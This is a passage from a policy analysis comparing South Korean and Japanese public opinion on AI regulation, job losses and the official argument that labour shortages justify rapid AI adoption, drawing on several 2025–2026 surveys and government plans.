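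*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries, including South Korea but not Japan. The survey described what people stand to gain or lose. About 60% of South Koreans favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support was similar in Italy and higher in the other nine countries, exceeding 80% in Britain. The South Korean result is close to the 65% who told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that regulation was needed, so a more specific proposal did not greatly reduce support.

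The survey also included an experiment in which respondents said how strictly they wanted to regulate AI if it eliminated jobs. The researchers varied whether firms made more profit and whether AI also created jobs. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and profits did not rise, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the employment scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum.

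These details affected people's answers, which suggests that many weigh what AI will do for them rather than agreeing to regulation out of habit, although the experiment did not ask them to give anything up themselves. Sacchi and Buzzelli summarise the pattern for the 11 countries together, and it may be stronger or weaker in South Korea. The fieldwork also began in 2024, before most of the recent growth in AI use. But if South Koreans respond as people elsewhere do, their widespread expectation of job losses should make them favour strict rules for AI at work, and convincing evidence of new jobs would make them more willing to accept looser ones.

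## Does the public accept that a shrinking workforce calls for rapid AI adoption?

Officials cite the shrinking workforce both to justify rapid AI adoption and light rules and to answer people who expect AI to destroy jobs. They argue that AI will mostly do work that nobody is available to do. People may agree that workers are scarce but still doubt that AI can replace the missing ones, or want strict rules anyway.

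### The officials' case

Japan's cabinet adopted its latest AI strategy, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, on 14 July 2026. In the plan, the Cabinet Office argues that the country can expect large benefits from AI "precisely because Japan faces serious challenges such as labor shortages". It promises support for firms in rural areas, where shortages are most obvious, and for local governments, which must keep services running as the population falls.

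The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a slide presentation from the same month, gives figures for this. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in 30 years. The presentation also cites a Mizuho Research & Technologies estimate that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Officials want the workers freed up to move into occupations that are still short of staff.

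There is little doubt that Japan is short of workers. 鹿庭 (2026), an economist at the research institute of Shinkin Central Bank, reports an unemployment rate of 2.4% in July 2026. In the Bank of Japan's June survey of businesses, the share of firms with too few workers was 37 percentage points higher than the share with too many. *生成 AI は人手不足の打開策となるか* (小林, 2026) reports that 427 Japanese firms went bankrupt in 2025 because they could not find enough staff, a record for the third year running.

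The government also uses the falling population to argue for changing the rules. In *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026), Jiji Press reported on policy guidelines in which the government planned a council to overhaul the laws on developing and using AI, and called for urgent changes in how people work with AI to cope with population decline. Japan has already passed one legal change, which lets organisations share personal data without consent if the data is used only for AI development or other statistical purposes, and penalises those that break the conditions. Japanese users of generative AI often worry about privacy, so people who accept that Japan needs AI may not accept this change.

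Population decline is only one of the official reasons for promoting AI in both countries. Japan's first AI plan, from December 2025, links AI to "industrial competitiveness and national security", according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. The second plan adds that Japan fell further behind other countries in AI use and private investment up to 2025, and should not depend too much on any one country or company. South Korean officials likewise present AI as a way to keep the economy growing while the workforce shrinks, but they also want the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

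### AI or foreign workers?

The most direct evidence comes from the August 2025 Keio–NIRA survey of Japanese workers. Okubo's group asked whether it would be more effective to respond to population decline by actively accepting more foreign workers and immigrants, or by raising productivity through AI, robots and faster digitalisation "without relying on foreigners". Workers preferred the second option by almost three to one, but about half chose neither. The table compares this result with answers to two other questions from the same survey.

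| Question | Answer | Share (%) | Opposite answer | Share (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More effective against population decline | AI, robots and digitalisation | 35 | Foreign workers and immigrants | 12 | about 53 |
| Employment of foreign workers | Increase it to relieve labour shortages | 24 | Reduce it to protect Japanese jobs | 25 | about 51 |
| Government promotion of immigration | Support | 15 | Oppose | 28 | about 57 |

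The 35% is hard to interpret because choosing AI also meant rejecting reliance on foreigners. Some people may have chosen it mainly because they want less immigration. Even if every worker who wanted fewer foreign employees chose AI, they would make up about 70% of its supporters, so at least 10% of all workers chose AI without wanting fewer foreign employees.

The question also asked people to choose between AI and immigration, a choice many may not see as necessary. The number of workers who wanted more foreign employees to relieve shortages was twice the number who called immigration the more effective remedy. At least 12% must therefore have wanted more foreign workers but chosen AI or neither option. 鹿庭 sees the two as complementary because investment in AI and robots could raise productivity and wages, which would help Japan compete with other countries for foreign workers.

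Workers also gave their views on a separate list of policies. More supported than opposed promoting AI and big data, but no policy had majority support. Work-style reform, which includes work–life balance and helping women advance at work, was among the most popular (40%). Bringing more women into work is another way to relieve a labour shortage, though people may support the reform simply because they want better working conditions. The list did not include later retirement.

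Officials treat the shrinking workforce as urgent, but population decline was not a leading concern for workers who voted in Japan's July 2025 upper house election. When asked to name up to five policies that influenced their choice, 28% included the low birth rate and population decline, and 4% ranked it first. For rising prices, the figures were 57% and 29%.

These results come from an online panel of people in work. Retired people, who depend more on care workers and are less exposed to job losses, might answer differently. The survey did not ask how quickly Japan should adopt AI or whether it should relax rules to do so. The preference for AI over immigration therefore supports only part of the demographic argument.

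The evidence for South Korea is less direct. Hankook's 2025 survey covered people's expectations of AI in detail, but none of its questions mentioned labour shortages. It can therefore show only whether South Koreans' other opinions are consistent with the labour-shortage argument.

### Do people's other opinions fit?

People who fully accept that a shrinking workforce calls for rapid AI adoption should expect AI to fill vacancies without doing much harm to people who need work. South Korean opinion does not fit this well, since 55% told Ipsos that AI would make the job market worse within three to five years. Pew's higher figure for expected job losses is weaker evidence because it covers 20 years, during which the number of workers will also fall.

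Japanese opinion fits the officials' view better. Only 31% expected AI to worsen the job market, so as many as 69% could share that view. But the most common answer was that AI would make no difference, which would be an odd answer from people who expected it to make up for millions of missing workers. Many who gave that answer may not expect AI to change much.

Keio University's *ポストコロナでのデジタル技術と就業者の実態に関する研究* (2026), the press release for the next Keio–NIRA survey, gives a similar impression. A quarter of Japanese workers expected AI to create good jobs in the long run, more than the share who did not. When asked whether generative AI would make their skills obsolete, 25% feared it would, 30% did not, and almost half took neither side. Officials have not yet persuaded these workers, but do not face widespread opposition from them.

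The Ipsos question is an imperfect test in both countries. Most people probably judge the job market by how easily someone can find a well-paid job. A labour shortage makes that easier, because employers who can't find staff have to offer more. People who believe AI will relieve the shortage might therefore say that AI will make the job market worse.

Majorities in both countries favour regulating AI, which counts against the officials' case for light rules. In the 2025 Keio–NIRA survey, workers who supported government regulation of generative AI outnumbered those who opposed it. The question gave examples of regulation, including transparency requirements for developers, limits on access to personal information and the removal of content that infringes copyright. Workers who supported promoting AI also outnumbered those who opposed it.

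Those two positions are compatible, because rules on training data and copyright fall mainly on companies that develop AI and would do little to delay a nursing home that wants a lifting robot. Officials could argue that rules on developers still raise prices or keep useful products out of the country. But they would have to show which rules do this, because people can't tell from a general warning about strict regulation what they would lose by keeping a particular safeguard.

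### Support for growth

South Koreans may support AI because they expect it to make the country richer, whether or not there is a labour shortage. In a 2025 Hankook survey, 81% agreed that AI would be a new engine of growth for the economy, and 16% disagreed. The share who agreed was seven points higher than a year earlier, a larger rise than chance would normally produce. This may be a return to earlier optimism, since 85% agreed in 2020, although that survey had no "don't know" option.

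Far fewer people expected a benefit soon. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 39% of South Koreans and 24% of Japanese thought AI would improve their country's economy in the next three to five years. Hankook set no time limit and asked only whether people agreed, which partly explains why its figure is twice as high. People may also call AI an engine of growth because it helps South Korea sell computer chips, regardless of its effect on other industries.

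In the Ipsos survey, only 14% of South Koreans expected AI to improve the job market, so at least 25% expected it to improve the economy but not the job market. In Japan, at least 7% did. In Hankook's survey, at least 49% agreed both that AI would drive growth and that it would widen the gap between rich and poor. These results fit the growth argument better than the demographic one, since these people seem to expect gains for the country that many workers will not share.

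The two arguments overlap, however, because an economy with fewer workers can keep growing only if each worker produces more. Some South Koreans may have had this in mind when they called AI an engine of growth. A survey could test this by asking the same people whether they would want rapid adoption if the workforce were stable.

In Japan, the growth argument for AI seems to persuade fewer people than the argument from population decline. While 24% of respondents expected AI to improve the economy, 35% of workers preferred AI to immigration as a remedy for population decline. The questions and samples differ, and people can prefer AI to immigration without having much confidence in AI. Even so, a Japanese official would probably do better to talk about understaffed hospitals and bus routes than about national growth, while the South Korean results favour emphasising growth.

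### Why accept a shortage and still fear for your job?

Japan is short of workers in some occupations and may soon have too many in others. *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (星野, 2026), a study for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, estimates that without wider use of AI, Japan would be short of about 15.7 million workers by 2050 compared with 2025. If software AI spread but robots did not, there would be a surplus of 8.2 million workers in some occupations, mainly office work, and a shortage of 5.5 million in others, such as care, construction and driving. If AI-controlled robots spread too, the country as a whole would have a surplus of about 13.4 million.

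These figures are scenarios. 星野 scored how easily AI could replace the tasks in each occupation and converted the scores into lower demand for workers, but employers may find new work for people instead. In this scenario, software AI alone would replace the equivalent of about 18.4 million workers, while the Cabinet Office cites an estimate of 12 million for AI, robots and self-driving vehicles together. With a shortage of 15.7 million, Japan would still be short of workers under the lower estimate but have too many under the higher one, so the demographic argument is much more reassuring if the lower figure is right.

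An office worker can reasonably believe that Japan needs more carers and still worry about being replaced. In *AI 活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*, Daiwa Institute of Research economists 田村, 山口 and colleagues (2026) expect that generative AI will mainly replace clerical work, while robots will replace people who carry, clean and pack.

Firms are also adopting AI fastest in industries where it does least to relieve the labour shortage. 小林 found that about 40% of Japanese information and communications firms and about 20% of retailers had introduced generative AI by 2025. The share was low in construction and transport, which are among the industries most short of staff. Much of their work is physical or too specialised for general-purpose tools. People who follow the news may therefore see AI replace office tasks years before they see it ease the shortage of construction workers.

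The same mismatch could explain some of the fear in South Korea, although S&P Global found little difference in worry between people with more and less education. If the mismatch were behind the fear, people with more education should be more worried, because they are more likely to do office work. South Koreans may be thinking about competition for good jobs in general, which can be fierce even when less attractive employers can't recruit.

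### How can officials answer these doubts?

Their best reply is that Japan can't keep its present mix of jobs and services whatever it does about AI. If nobody replaces retiring drivers and carers, bus routes will close and families will have to provide more care. AI might threaten some office jobs, but it would also free people for work the country badly needs. Higher productivity would then let employers pay them more.

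Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledges the threat to employment in its second plan, particularly from AI that can plan and carry out tasks by itself. It promises to study where AI replaces workers and where it helps them, and to base policy on the results. It also promises retraining, including for "Advanced Essential Workers", people in essential jobs who use digital technology to earn more than such jobs pay now. Higher pay would address the objection that an office worker who moves into care would probably take a pay cut, but the approach depends on wages rising and on people being willing to switch to physically demanding work in middle age.

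How far wages could rise depends partly on productivity. 田村 and colleagues estimate that generative AI could add 0.5 percentage points a year to Japanese labour productivity growth over ten years. The gain would be 0.9 points with robots, and 1.5 if adoption sped up further. In government projections cited in the second plan, faster adoption adds 0.2 points to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital, so the figures are not directly comparable. Higher productivity also does not guarantee that workers will receive the gains. Officials point out that Japanese real wages have risen only about 3% in 30 years.

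Officials say in the Cabinet Office's presentation that getting more people to use AI requires teaching them why they need it and how to use it well. Such teaching could help persuade the many Japanese who see no use for AI in their own lives. It is less likely to reduce fear of job losses, since South Koreans are already enthusiastic about AI products and still expect a worse job market. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recommends retraining and strong safety nets for the workers most at risk, which address that fear more directly. Officials could test their reply by asking office workers whether they would move into care, construction or driving, and at what wage.
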